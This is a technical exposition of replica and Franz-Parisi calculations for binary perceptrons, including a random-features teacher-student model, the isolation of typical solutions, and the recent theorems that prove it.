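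The next step is to average over the random layer. For fixed student weights, the projected weights are Gaussian, and those of two students have covariance q. One can then replace the sum over all weight settings with a sum over values of the order parameters, counting how many settings produce each value. This introduces a partner variable for each order parameter (q̂, p̂, p̂_d and r̂), which enforces the chosen value like a Lagrange multiplier.

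For large N, each term in the sum is the exponential of N times a function of these eight variables. The saddle point, where this function is stationary, then dominates the sum. One evaluates the function there and takes n to zero, as for the plain perceptron.

Loureiro identifies two steps in this procedure that mathematicians cannot justify in general: exchanging the limits of large N and small n, and extending a formula derived for whole numbers n to values near zero. The procedure also assumes replica symmetry, which has been proved for convex training problems and for cases where the student's model matches the process that generated the data, but neither condition holds here.

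### The entropy formula

The result is

φ = −½q̂(1 − q) + ½α_D(p_d p̂_d + p p̂) − α_D r r̂ + G_SS + α_D G_SE + α G_E.

Writing E_x for an average over a standard Gaussian variable x, with H as defined earlier, the three G terms are

G_SS = E_x[ ln(2 cosh(√q̂ x)) ],

G_SE = −½ ln η + [(p̂ + r̂²)(1 − q) − (p̂ + p̂_d)q]/(2η), with η = 1 + (p̂ + p̂_d)(1 − q),

G_E = 2 E_x[ H(−Mx/√(Q − M²)) × ln H((κ − √Q x)/√(Q_d − Q)) ].

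G_SS and the first term of φ give the entropy of weight settings with overlap q, without accounting for patterns or projected weights. When q and q̂ are zero, the two terms sum to ln 2, the entropy per weight of all 2^N settings.

G_SE, together with the remaining terms in φ that contain partner variables, accounts for the random layer. It measures how easily weights with overlap q produce projected weights with the chosen values of p, p_d and r. It carries a factor of α_D because there are D projected weights, and the plain perceptron has no such term.

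G_E is the effect of one pattern, and it is always negative because each pattern rules out some solutions. The variable x represents the part of the weighted sum that all sampled students share. For a given x, the H inside the logarithm is the fraction of these students that classify the pattern with margin κ. The other H gives more weight to values of x that agree with the teacher's label. If the students share nothing and the margin is zero, G_E is −ln 2, so each pattern halves the number of solutions, as in the simple count with random labels.

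Setting the derivatives of φ to zero gives eight equations. One of them is

q = E_x[ tanh²(√q̂ x) ],

which also appears in Malatesta's treatment of the plain binary perceptron. There, as Malatesta notes, one can solve such equations by simple repetition: guess the values, put them into the right-hand sides and continue until they stop changing.

### The interpolation threshold and the maximum margin

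The interpolation threshold α_c, the counterpart of the plain perceptron's capacity, is the constraint density at which φ reaches zero when κ = 0. At α_T = 2, Baldassi and colleagues found α_c ≈ 1.045. For the example with 1,000 inputs and 2,000 patterns, this gives:

| Student weights N | Constraint density α | Overparameterisation 1/α | Inputs per weight α_D | Typical number of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
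| 1,000 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | none |
| 1,914 | 1.045 | 0.96 | 0.52 | at the threshold |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | exponentially many |
| 40,000 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.025 | exponentially many |

The threshold can exceed 1 because these labels follow a rule, which would be impossible if they were random. The teacher has only 1,000 binary weights, so for given inputs the 2,000 labels contain at most 1,000 bits, or half a bit each. The student still needs almost twice as many weights as the teacher. The threshold depends only on the data and the architecture, so no training algorithm can fit the data above it. Algorithms that run in a reasonable time stop finding solutions at a somewhat lower density.

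The same formula gives the maximum margin κ_max, which is the value of κ at which the entropy reaches zero as κ increases with α and α_T fixed. At α = 0.5 and α_T = 8, κ_max is about 0.85, as mentioned earlier. At κ_max the number of solutions is no longer exponential in N, but their typical overlap is still below 1, as at the capacity of the plain binary perceptron. Baldassi and colleagues later use maximum-margin solutions as references for locating dense regions.

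Two sentences in the original paper reverse an inequality. One describes the loss as counting patterns whose stability is greater than the margin, and an appendix repeats this, but the accompanying formula correctly counts those whose stability is smaller. The other links a non-negative entropy to the disappearance of solutions, although solutions exist precisely where the entropy is non-negative. The appendix also omits a factor of 2 inside the logarithm in its random-label version of G_SS, which would lower the entropy by ln 2.

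### The stabilities of typical solutions

The saddle point also gives the distribution of stabilities. For typical solutions with κ = 0, it is

P(Δ) = (2/√(Q_d − Q)) × E_x[ G((Δ − √Q x)/√(Q_d − Q)) × H(−Mx/√(Q − M²)) / H(−√Q x/√(Q_d − Q)) ]

for positive Δ and zero otherwise, where G is the standard Gaussian density. For each value of the shared part x, the stabilities follow a Gaussian with its negative portion removed. The overall distribution is a weighted mixture of these cut-off Gaussians.

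Baldassi and colleagues tested the formula with a Monte Carlo search that rejects any change that adds errors. They ran it at α_T = 1.4, 5 and 10, using 40 training sets with two random restarts each. The histograms of stabilities matched the predictions, and the peak near zero, described earlier, was most pronounced at low α_T. The match supports the replica calculation as a description of typical solutions, although the search can reach them only in fairly small networks.

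Because every feature is +1 or −1, the earlier formula for local energy applies unchanged.Putting P(Δ) into it gives the average training error at any distance from a typical solution, without first finding a solution.

### Very few patterns per input

Two limits help to check the formula and show what adding weights does. In the first, the teacher has far more weights than there are patterns, so α_T approaches zero. The training set then reveals almost nothing about the teacher's rule, and the labels look random to the student. At the saddle point, r = 0, p = q, p_d = 1, and the partner variables p̂, p̂_d and r̂ vanish. The entropy becomes

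φ = −½q̂(1 − q) + E_x[ ln(2 cosh(√q̂ x)) ] + α E_x[ ln H((κ − √q x)/√(1 − q)) ].

This is the formula for a plain binary perceptron with random labels, so the interpolation threshold is again the Krauth–Mézard value of about 0.833. The formula no longer depends on μ₁ or μ⋆, so the choice of nonlinear function doesn't matter. When α is also small, the saddle-point equations give q ≈ 0.64α. At α = 0.05, two typical solutions have an overlap of only about 0.03 and differ in 48 per cent of their weights.

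### Unlimited weights

In the second limit, N goes to infinity while the training set and the teacher stay fixed, so α approaches zero at constant α_T. The overlap q again goes to zero, and two typical solutions agree on about half their weights, as two random settings would. Their projected weights nevertheless remain correlated with each other and with the teacher. For small α_T, expanding the formula gives p ≈ 0.41α_T and r ≈ 0.51α_T. These correlations are possible because there are far more weights than inputs, and many different weight settings produce similar projected weights. Comparing the students' weights directly would therefore not reveal that they had learned related rules.

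The entropy in this limit is

φ ≈ ln 2 + α_D δφ,

where δφ depends on α_T, the margin and the nonlinear function, but not on N. Multiplying by N shows that the number of solutions is about 2^N × e^(Dδφ). Each additional weight doubles the number of solutions, but it also doubles the number of possible settings, so the fraction of settings that fit the data settles at a constant. When there are few patterns per input, this fraction is roughly 1/2^P. Extra weights beyond this point do not make a randomly chosen setting any more likely to be a solution.

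The stability distribution also converges, because M, Q and Q_d approach values that depend only on α_T and the nonlinear function. Its density at the threshold, P(0), remains positive, so training error still rises steeply around a typical solution however many weights one adds.

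## Calculating the Franz-Parisi free entropy

The training error rises steeply around typical solutions, but other solutions could still lie nearby, since a few perturbations may cause no errors. Checking this requires counting the solutions near a reference solution. Belief Propagation estimates this count for one reference in one finite network, while the Franz-Parisi free entropy gives it for nearly all references of a chosen kind, in the limit of very large networks.

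### Origin in the physics of glasses

The method comes from research on glasses and spin glasses, the disordered magnets for which physicists developed the replica method. These systems can stay trapped for a very long time in metastable states, which resist small changes but do not have the lowest free energy. In *Recipes for metastable states in Spin Glasses*, Franz and Parisi (1995) looked for such states by linking two copies of the same system. The first copy is in thermal equilibrium and serves as the reference, and the second must keep a fixed overlap with it. *Effective potential in glassy systems* calls this relation asymmetric because the second copy depends on the first but does not influence it.

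Franz and Parisi defined a potential as the minimum work needed to hold the second copy at a given overlap. In the model they studied, the potential at high temperature rises steadily with the overlap, so a system that starts close to the reference drifts away. Below a certain temperature, the potential has a second minimum at high overlap, where the system can get stuck. They identified such minima with metastable states and supported this by calculating how a system evolves from an equilibrium starting point.

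Huang and Kabashima applied the method to the binary perceptron in 2014. They treated the number of training errors as the energy and set both temperatures to zero, so that both copies are solutions. The free energy then reduces to minus an entropy, so a minimum of the potential becomes a maximum of the entropy curve. A maximum at a short distance would mean that the reference belongs to a small cluster of solutions. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) describes the Franz-Parisi entropy as a typical local entropy.

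### Definition

The Franz-Parisi free entropy at distance d is the result of four steps:

1. Generate a random training set and draw a reference w̃ uniformly from all solutions with margin at least κ̃.
2. Count the weight settings at distance d from w̃ whose margin is at least κ. Call this number C(w̃, d).
3. Take the logarithm of the count and divide it by N.
4. Average over references, then over training sets.

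As a formula,

φ_FP(d) = (1/N) ⟨ (1/Z̃) Σ ln C(w̃, d) ⟩,

where the sum runs over all Z̃ possible references and the angle brackets denote the average over training sets.

Franz and Parisi assumed that nearly every reference and every realisation of the disorder gives the same value in a large system. If so, φ_FP describes both the average and almost any single reference.

When κ̃ = κ, about e^(Nφ_FP(d)) of the e^(Nφ) solutions lie at distance d from a typical reference. A second solution drawn at random is therefore at this distance with probability e^(−N(φ − φ_FP(d))). For 10,000 weights and a gap of 0.01 between the two entropies, the probability is e^(−100). *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) interprets the potential as a measure of how unlikely each overlap is.

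### Why the logarithm comes before the average

Physicists call the average of a logarithm "quenched" and the logarithm of an average "annealed". The annealed version is much easier to calculate. As Malatesta notes, it is an upper bound on the quenched version, but it can be too high.

The difference is easy to calculate for a network with 1,000 patterns and many more weights. At d = 0.1, each pattern stays correctly classified after a random perturbation roughly independently of the others, with a probability of 50 per cent if it was at the threshold and close to 100 per cent if it was far from it. The fraction of perturbed settings that are still solutions is the product of these 1,000 probabilities.

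If the stabilities are half-Gaussian, the probabilities have an arithmetic mean of 0.795 and a geometric mean of 0.779. The product for a typical reference is around 0.779^1,000, but the average of the product over all references and training sets is 0.795^1,000. The average is about e^20, or nearly 500 million, times larger because it is dominated by rare combinations of training set and reference in which unusually few patterns lie near the threshold.

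The Franz-Parisi free entropy takes the logarithm of the number of neighbours at distance d for each reference solution separately, then averages over references and training sets. This prevents a small minority of solutions with enormous numbers of neighbours from dominating the result. They can dominate if one averages over references before taking the logarithm and over training sets afterwards, even if almost every other solution has no neighbours. That alternative amounts to counting pairs of solutions at distance d, as Huang, Wong and Kabashima did in 2013.

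### Two replica tricks

The logarithm and the division by Z̃ make the definition hard to average over training sets. The calculation replaces both with powers:

ln C = slope of C^s at s = 0,

1/Z̃ = Z̃^(n−1) at n = 0.

For example, if C is 1,000, then C^s rises from 1 at s = 0 to 1.00693 at s = 0.001. This is a rise of 6.93 per unit of s, close to ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91.

When n and s are whole numbers, these powers count combinations of n reference weight vectors and s constrained ones that share a training set. Every constrained vector must lie at distance d from the first reference, but its distance from the others is not fixed. One does the calculation for whole numbers and then takes both n and s to zero. In that limit, the remaining n − 1 references give the division by Z̃, without which training sets with more solutions would count for more in the average.

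Franz and Parisi also tried giving each reference its own group of constrained copies. The two arrangements gave the same results, and they considered the choice mainly a matter of taste.

As in the calculation of the total entropy, averaging over the patterns leaves an expression that depends only on overlaps. For random labels, replica symmetry reduces these to four:

| Symbol | Overlap between |
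|---|---|
| q | two references |
| p | two constrained vectors |
| t₁ | a constrained vector and the first reference |
| t₀ | a constrained vector and any other reference |

The letter p has a different meaning here than in the random-features model, where it stood for a projected overlap. The chosen distance d fixes t₁ at 1 − 2d, and the calculation determines the other three.

When a constrained vector is almost identical to the reference, t₀ is close to q. Two constrained vectors that each differ from the reference in a small fraction d of their weights usually differ from each other in a fraction of about 2d, so p is close to 1 − 4d. At the distance where most solutions lie, a constrained vector is a typical solution, and if κ̃ = κ, all four overlaps are equal.

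### The formula for random labels

Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks*, give the replica-symmetric result for any pair of margins:

φ_FP = −½p̂(1 − p) + t₀t̂₀ − t₁t̂₁ + G_S + αG_E.

The variables with hats are again partner variables that enforce the overlaps. Writing E for an average over two independent standard Gaussian variables x and y, the entropic term is

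G_S = E[ Σ π(w̃) ln(2 cosh(√(p̂ − t̂₀²/q̂) y + (t̂₀/√q̂) x + (t̂₁ − t̂₀)w̃)) ],

where the sum is over w̃ = +1 and w̃ = −1, and π(w̃) = e^(√q̂ x w̃)/(2 cosh(√q̂ x)).

This term describes a single weight. The factor π(w̃) is the probability that the reference's weight is w̃, given an influence x shared by all the references. The logarithm measures how freely the constrained weight can still vary, given that the term with t̂₁ − t̂₀ pulls it towards the reference's value. Adding the whole single-weight term to the terms outside G_S and G_E gives the entropy of weight settings with the required overlaps, before the patterns' constraints are applied.

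The energetic term describes a single pattern:

G_E = E[ (H(a)/H(b)) × ln H(c) ],

with

a = (√γ(κ̃ − √q x) − (t₁ − t₀)y)/√(γ(1 − q) − (t₁ − t₀)²),

b = (κ̃ − √q x)/√(1 − q),

c = (κ − t₀x/√q − √γ y)/√(1 − p),

γ = p − t₀²/q.

Here x is the part of the weighted sum shared by all the references, and y is an additional part shared by the constrained vectors. H(c) is the fraction of constrained vectors that classify the pattern with margin κ. The ratio H(a)/H(b) restricts the average to cases where the reference classifies the pattern with margin κ̃. G_E is thus the average logarithm of the fraction of nearby weight settings that fit a pattern, given that the reference fits it.

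Without patterns, the formula should reproduce the upper bound h(d). The overlaps q and t₀ are then zero, as are p̂ and t̂₀, which leaves

φ_FP = ln(2 cosh t̂₁) − t₁t̂₁, with t₁ = tanh t̂₁.

At d = 0.1, t₁ is 0.8 and t̂₁ is about 1.10. The result is 1.204 − 0.879 = 0.325, the same as the upper bound.

With very few patterns per weight, expanding the formula gives

φ_FP(d) ≈ h(d) + α E_Δ[ ln H( (κ − (1 − 2d)Δ)/(2√(d(1 − d))) ) ],

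where E_Δ is an average over the reference's stabilities. For typical references at α = 0.05 and d = 0.1, this lowers the local entropy from 0.325 to about 0.313. The earlier rough estimate, h(d) + α ln(1 − δE(d)), is the annealed version of this formula, because it averages over the stabilities before taking the logarithm. At short distances and higher constraint densities, the two can differ much more.

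The curve's maximum provides another check. As Huang and Kabashima note, it should equal the entropy of all solutions, because nearly all of them lie at the typical distance from the reference.

### What the overparameterised model adds

In the random-features model, Baldassi and colleagues also had to track the projected weights. The references and the constrained vectors each have four overlaps, defined as in the total entropy. The overlap between a constrained vector's projected weights and those of a reference is k₁ for the first reference and k₀ for the others.

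The covariance between the weighted sums of the first reference and a constrained vector is

T₁ = μ⋆²t₁ + μ₁²k₁ ≈ 0.36t₁ + 0.64k₁.

Choosing a distance fixes only t₁. The value of k₁ is the one shared by the most solutions at that distance, so the calculation allows for flips that change many weights but largely preserve the rule.

The entropic term has the same form as for random labels. The energetic term also averages over the teacher's output, because the reference and constrained vectors must both agree with the same teacher. The third term, G_SE, has the same role as in the total entropy, but covers both the reference and constrained vectors. All its integrals are Gaussian, so Baldassi and colleagues could write it out in full.

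### Solving the equations

The equations for the reference do not contain the constrained vectors. Franz and Parisi regarded this as a good consistency check, since an equilibrium system should not be affected by a second system that someone compares with it. It also makes the computation easier. For random labels, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose α, κ̃ and κ.
2. Solve the reference's two equations,

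   q = E_x[ tanh²(√q̂ x) ],

   q̂ = (α/(1 − q)) E_x[ (G(b)/H(b))² ],

   where b is defined as above and G is the standard Gaussian density. Simple repetition works here, as it does for the total entropy.
3. Choose a distance and set t₁ = 1 − 2d.
4. Find p, t₀, p̂, t̂₀ and t̂₁ by setting the derivatives of φ_FP with respect to these five variables to zero.
5. Put all the values into the formula.
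6. Move to a slightly different distance and repeat from step 3, using the previous values as the starting guess.

The derivative with respect to t₁ remains unconstrained because it determines the slope of the curve. In the overparameterised model, the reference has the same eight unknowns as the total entropy, and step 4 has 15 unknowns instead of five.

Huang and Kabashima multiplied the contribution of each solution by e^(x w̃·w) instead of fixing the distance, where the strength x plays the same role as the bias in Belief Propagation. A standard transformation then turns the result into a function of distance. Since x is half the slope of the entropy curve, several distances can have the same x where the curve is not concave. Simply increasing x would skip some of these distances, so they fixed the overlap and searched numerically for the x that produced it. They suggested estimating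 the integrals by random sampling.

### Choosing the references and the solutions to count

The result depends on which solutions serve as references. Setting κ̃ = 0 gives typical solutions. A larger κ̃, up to κ_max, gives typical members of a much smaller group, so a calculation designed for typical solutions can also reach atypical ones, including any in dense regions.

One can also draw references according to a training loss. The reference's probability is then proportional to e^(−β̃L), where L is the total loss over the training set, and a large β̃ concentrates the draw on the minimisers. One form of the cross-entropy loss, which Baldassi and colleagues used in their 2022 experiments, is

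ℓ(Δ) = ln(1 + e^(−2γΔ))/(2γ),

where γ here is an adjustable scale. At γ = 1, a pattern exactly at the threshold costs 0.35, and one with stability 1 costs 0.06. The loss therefore favours references with larger stabilities, even among weights that make no errors. The replica calculation can accommodate this because the total loss is a sum over patterns, so each pattern contributes a separate factor to the probability. In 2023, Baldassi and colleagues used this approach to study the minimisers of a general loss in perceptrons with continuous weights.

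The margin κ required of the counted solutions need not equal the reference's margin κ̃. Most calculations set κ to zero, so that every solution counts. If κ is no larger than κ̃, the reference also meets the margin requirement.

Raising κ can greatly reduce the count. If a pattern has stability 0.4 under the reference, flipping a random 1 per cent of the weights leaves its stability positive about 98 per cent of the time, but above 0.4 only about 48 per cent of the time. A reference can therefore have many neighbours with zero margin and none with its own margin, so a claim that a solution is isolated has to specify both the solution's margin and the margin required of its neighbours.

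### Where the calculation can fail

In the three-weight example, neither reference has a solution at d = 1/3, so the count is zero and its logarithm is undefined. In such cases, the replica-symmetric formula often gives a finite negative number, although with binary weights neither the local entropy nor the total entropy can be negative. Baldassi and colleagues (2021) take a negative value as a sign that the replica-symmetric assumption has failed and that there are no solutions at that distance.

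With continuous weights, the calculation measures a volume instead of counting points, so the entropy can be negative even when solutions exist. If the solutions filled a tenth of the available range in each of N independent directions, they would occupy 1/10^N of the total volume. The entropy relative to the whole space would be ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3 per weight, although there would be infinitely many solutions. Only an entropy of minus infinity would mean that the volume was zero.

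Numerical errors are a particular problem near d = 0, where one would look for isolation. Both t₁ and p approach 1 there, so the denominator √(1 − p) approaches zero. The other square root, √(γ(1 − q) − (t₁ − t₀)²), contains the difference between two nearly equal numbers, and small rounding errors can exceed it. In the same limit, t̂₁ grows without bound. These problems are why the published curves for the plain and overparameterised perceptrons are incomplete at short distances. The value at d = 0 is zero, because the only weight setting there is the reference itself. Huang and Kabashima expanded the equations by hand to find how the curve behaves just above d = 0, and their result is central to whether typical solutions are isolated.

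The assumption of replica symmetry may also be wrong. Krauth and Mézard's analysis supports it for the references in the plain binary perceptron at every constraint density below capacity. It could still fail for the constrained vectors, because the solutions at a given distance could form several distant clusters. Two solutions from the same cluster would then have a higher overlap than two from different clusters.

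One can test for this with one-step replica symmetry breaking. It divides the constrained vectors into groups of size m, with overlap p₁ inside a group and p₀ between groups, and replaces the logarithm in the energetic term with

(1/m) ln E_z[ H(c′)^m ], where c′ = (κ − √(p₁ − p₀) z − t₀x/√q − √γ y)/√(1 − p₁)

and γ is now p₀ − t₀²/q. The entropic term changes in a similar way. If the equations have only solutions with p₁ = p₀, the dependence on z disappears and the replica-symmetric formula returns.

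Baldassi and colleagues (2021) did this check for several values of α and the two margins. At large distances, every starting guess led back to p₁ = p₀. At short distances they also found no other solution, but numerical problems prevented them from trying different starting guesses. The check therefore supports the curve more strongly at large distances than at short ones. For continuous weights with a negative margin, replica symmetry is known to fail in part of the phase diagram, where Baldassi and colleagues (2023) used one-step replica symmetry breaking to calculate the capacity.

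Simplified versions of the calculation can fail to detect that solutions are isolated. *Finding the right path* (2025) used an annealed form of the replica calculation to apply the Franz-Parisi method to solutions on connected paths through weight space. This calculation classified the solutions as isolated over a narrower range of α and κ than a separate local stability test did.

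## Testing whether typical solutions are isolated

The Franz-Parisi curve starts from zero at d = 0, and its direction from there shows whether the reference solution is isolated. If the curve rises, the reference has exponentially many solutions close by. If it falls below zero, there are no solutions at the shortest distances.

For typical solutions with zero margin, the replica calculation gives a falling curve at every constraint density. Huang and Kabashima showed this for random labels by deriving the slope near d = 0 analytically. The slope has a positive term that grows like ln(1/d) as d shrinks and a negative term whose size grows like α/√d. For any α > 0, the negative term dominates at small enough d, so the curve starts with an infinitely steep drop. They also solved the equations numerically and found that the gap between a typical solution and its nearest neighbours narrows as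 α falls. The dip was hard to resolve numerically at small α, so the evidence there is the slope formula.

In 2021, Baldassi and colleagues reported the same result for every α below capacity, relying on Huang and Kabashima's calculation for the shortest distances. A year later, Baldassi and colleagues found that the curve for zero-margin references is also negative near d = 0 in the random-features model, even with strong overparameterisation. This depends on binary weights, since typical solutions are not isolated when the weights are continuous.

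### An estimate for short distances

The earlier annealed estimate of the local entropy, h(d) + α ln(1 − δE(d)), shows roughly how wide the empty zone is. It assumes half-Gaussian stabilities, which typical solutions have only when α is small. For random labels and small d, its two parts are approximately

entropy gained from the choice of flips ≈ d ln(1/d),

entropy lost to the patterns ≈ (2/π)α√d ≈ 0.64α√d.

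Reducing d from 0.0001 to 0.000001 divides the gain by about 70 but the loss by only 10, so for any positive α the loss exceeds the gain at short enough distances. *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem* (Huang, Wong and Kabashima, 2013) derived an equivalent formula by counting pairs of solutions.

The full estimate crosses zero at these distances:

| Constraint density α | Overparameterisation 1/α | Distance at which the estimate crosses zero | Flips in a network of a million weights |
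|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.00018 | 180 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.00003 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.000006 | 6 |

Halving α makes the empty zone roughly five times narrower, but the zone never disappears. The same argument applies to the random-features model, because its density of stabilities at the threshold also stays positive.

Many other random constraint problems behave differently. In random k-SAT, each constraint involves only k variables. If there are few constraints, many variables appear in none of them and can change freely, so typical solutions have many neighbours. Variables begin to freeze only above some positive density of constraints. In a perceptron, as Gong and Li point out, each pattern's constraint involves every weight, so flipping one weight affects all the constraints.

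### Why small networks hide the isolation

These distances apply to very large networks. At α = 0.05, the distance of 0.000006 amounts to less than one weight in a network with fewer than about 170,000 weights, so the empty zone cannot exist in a network that small.

The number of solutions one flip away makes this concrete. With Gaussian inputs, a single flip leaves a given pattern correctly classified with probability of about 1 − 0.64/√N. There are αN patterns and N possible flips, so under the same assumptions the expected number of single flips that lead to another solution is about

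N × e^(−0.64α√N).

| Weights N | Expected neighbours at α = 0.5 | Expected neighbours at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 360 |
| 10,000 | 10^−10 | 410 |
| 100,000 | 10^−39 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−132 | 10^−8 |

An experiment with 1,000 weights at α = 0.05 would find hundreds of single-flip neighbours around a typical solution, with no sign that it becomes isolated in larger networks. Repeating the experiment with 4,000 weights would be even more misleading, because the expected number of neighbours rises to about 530. It then falls, but drops below one only beyond about 140,000 weights. At α = 0.5, single-flip neighbours are already rare with 1,000 weights, but the expected number of solutions exactly three flips away is still about three.

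Huang and colleagues warned in 2013 that solutions may not be strictly isolated in finite networks, and suggested that this explains why some local search methods succeed when both N and α are small. Simulated annealing, a randomised search, also succeeded at low α, which Baldassi and colleagues attribute to the small size of their networks.

The square root in the exponent comes from the patterns closest to the threshold. Suppose the inputs are +1 or −1 and N is odd, so ties are impossible. Flipping a weight then changes every stability by exactly 2/√N, so it can only break patterns whose stability is smaller than that. A typical solution has about 1.6α√N such patterns when α is small, and a random flip breaks each with probability about one half. With 1,001 weights at α = 0.05, there are usually two or three of them, so between an eighth and a quarter of all flips are harmless. With a million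 weights there are about 80, and the chance that a flip breaks none of them is about 1 in 10^24.

This also limits what the isolation of typical solutions means in practice. They are isolated in the limit where the numbers of patterns and weights grow together at fixed α. If the training set instead stays at P patterns while the number of weights N grows, the number of patterns that flipping one weight could misclassify is about 1.6P/√N, which falls below one when N exceeds about 2.5P². For 500 patterns, this happens at about 640,000 weights. Beyond that point, most single flips around a typical solution cause no errors.

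There is also no obvious way to test whether a particular solution in a large network is isolated. Li and Schoenbach (2026), in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, note that one would have to show that no other solution lies within a distance proportional to N, and the number of settings to check grows exponentially with N. Confirming the replica prediction therefore required a mathematical proof.

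### The first proofs: symmetric perceptrons

Mathematicians first proved isolation for a variant that Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová introduced in 2019. In the symmetric binary perceptron, the weighted sum for each pattern has to be small instead of having the right sign:

|w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂ + … + w_Nξ_N|/√N ≤ κ, with κ > 0.

If w is a solution, so is −w, and this symmetry makes the number of solutions much more predictable. A fixed fraction p of all weight settings satisfies each pattern, where p is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies between −κ and κ. The average number of solutions is therefore 2^N × p^(αN), and the capacity is the constraint density α at which this average stops being exponentially large. For κ = 1, p is about 0.68 and the capacity is about 1.82 patterns per weight.

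The proofs start from the planted model, in which one chooses the weights first and then draws random patterns that these weights satisfy. Isolation is easy to prove for the planted solution because the expected number of other solutions nearby shrinks to zero as N grows.

This result is hard to transfer to ordinary training sets because planting makes a training set more likely in proportion to its number of solutions. In the earlier example of 100 training sets, planting would produce the one with a billion solutions 99.99 per cent of the time. We can therefore infer little about ordinary training sets from planted ones unless nearly all training sets have close to the average number of solutions.

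In *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, Perkins and Xu (2021) proved that a typical solution of the symmetric model is isolated at every constraint density below capacity. It has no neighbours almost up to the distance at which their expected number in the planted model stops shrinking with N, which is about 0.0014 for κ = 1 and α = 0.5. For the proof, they added the patterns one at a time and showed that the logarithm of the number of solutions stays within order ln N of the logarithm of the average. Any event that is sufficiently unlikely in planted training sets is therefore also unlikely in ordinary ones, and having a close neighbour is such an event. The proof assumed that an explicit function has only one turning point below d = 1/2, which they checked only by plotting it.

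In the same month, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) removed this assumption in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*. They also showed that the number of solutions divided by its average follows a lognormal distribution in the limit of large N, so this ratio neither vanishes nor grows without bound. Every event whose probability vanishes in planted training sets therefore also has vanishing probability in ordinary ones, so isolation in planted sets directly implies isolation in ordinary ones.

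Neither argument works for the ordinary perceptron, where the typical number of solutions is exponentially smaller than the average at every constraint density. Planting also detectably changes the training set. If one multiplies each pattern by its label and adds up the results, every term in a planted training set has a positive component along the planted weights. At zero margin, this increases the squared length of the sum by a factor of about 1 + 0.64α, an increase of 32 per cent at α = 0.5. In spring 2026, Gong, Huang and colleagues still described isolation in the ordinary perceptron only as widely believed, in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*.

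### A theorem for general perceptrons

Gong and Li proved it that October. They showed that for every α > 0 there are positive constants δ and c such that, for large enough N, all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within δN flips, with probability at least 1 − e^(−c√N).

The pattern entries must be independent draws from a single distribution with mean zero and variance one, such as Gaussian or ±1 inputs. The theorem covers the ordinary perceptron at every margin, provided that neighbours must meet the same margin as the solution. It also covers the symmetric perceptron and many other rules that determine which weighted sums are acceptable. It goes further than Krauth and Mézard's original picture, in which a typical solution could still share its cluster with others.

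The main obstacle was the number of solutions, Z. The share of solutions with a close neighbour is a ratio with Z in the denominator, and Z depends on the same patterns that determine which weight settings are solutions. The proofs for the symmetric model controlled Z by showing that it stays close to its average. Gong and Li's argument does not require any information about the size of Z:

1. Let the number of patterns vary randomly around P, following a Poisson distribution. Each pattern permits some collection of weight settings and rules out the rest. With a Poisson number of patterns, the number that permit exactly one given collection is independent of the number that permit exactly another.
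2. Suppose that w is a solution, and ask whether a nearby setting w′ is one too. Additional patterns that permit w can only remove other solutions. They make w′ less likely to survive and make 1/Z larger.
3. Because these two quantities move in opposite directions, the average of their product is at most the product of their averages. This is an application of the FKG inequality, a standard result in probability theory. It separates the survival of w′ from 1/Z.
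4. Add up the bounds over all pairs of nearby settings. Z then drops out, because the probabilities of drawing each solution sum to at most one.
5. Return to exactly P patterns, which multiplies the bound by no more than 3√P.

The result is that the expected share of solutions with a neighbour within a given distance is at most

3√P × Σ e^(−PΔ/2),

where the sum runs over all settings w′ within that distance of w, for whichever w makes it largest. Here Δ is the probability that a random pattern permits exactly one of w and w′. Gong and Li show that Δ is at least a constant times √d at short distances. The sum is therefore a contest between the number of possible flips and a loss proportional to α√d, as in the estimate above.

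For Gaussian inputs and zero margin, Δ is about (2/π)√d, but the bound contains only half of it. At α = 0.5, this gives a guaranteed empty zone about 0.0003 wide, or 300 flips in a million weights, compared with 2,000 in the estimate. The theorem confirms that the zone exists at every α.

According to the paper's statement on AI use, the language model GPT-6 proposed using a Poisson number of patterns with the FKG inequality. Gong and Li then found that the argument extends to general perceptrons, and they verified the mathematics themselves.

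The fraction e^(−c√N) is "stretched exponential": it shrinks faster than any power of N but more slowly than e^(−cN). Gong and Li argue that this rate is natural because solutions with very close neighbours determine it. A solution has on the order of √N patterns near the threshold, and all of them must stay satisfied after a single flip. The bound is much stronger at longer distances. If we ignore neighbours that differ in less than some small fixed fraction of the weights, the share of solutions with another solution within δN flips is exponentially small in N. A solution with exponentially many others within δN flips must have some of them beyond that small fraction, so any dense regions contain only an exponentially small share of all solutions.

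### Does the theorem reach the random-features model?

As stated, it does not. In the random-features model, the N features of a pattern are not independent, because they all depend on the same D inputs. Even in the plain teacher-student version, multiplying the patterns by their labels biases them towards the teacher's weights, so their mean is no longer zero.

The Poisson part of the proof still applies, because it requires only that the labelled patterns be independent draws from a single distribution, and they are when the random layer and the teacher are fixed. The proof lacks a lower bound on Δ for every pair of nearby weight settings.

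At zero margin, the labels do not complicate this step, because whenever two students' outputs differ, exactly one of them matches the correct label. One would therefore have to show that changing a small fraction d of the weights changes the student's output on at least a constant times √d of all inputs. Gaussian equivalence makes this plausible, because the noise-like part of each feature gives every weight flip an almost independent effect on the weighted sum. But the bound would have to hold for all 2^N weight settings at once, and the existing proofs of Gaussian equivalence are about training losses. The evidence that typical solutions of the overparameterised model are isolated is therefore still the replica calculation.

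## Choosing other reference solutions to find the dense regions

The Franz-Parisi curve describes only the surroundings of the reference solutions used to compute it. Solutions drawn uniformly are isolated, but a small minority of solutions could have very different surroundings without changing the curve. Finding flat solutions requires drawing rarer references.

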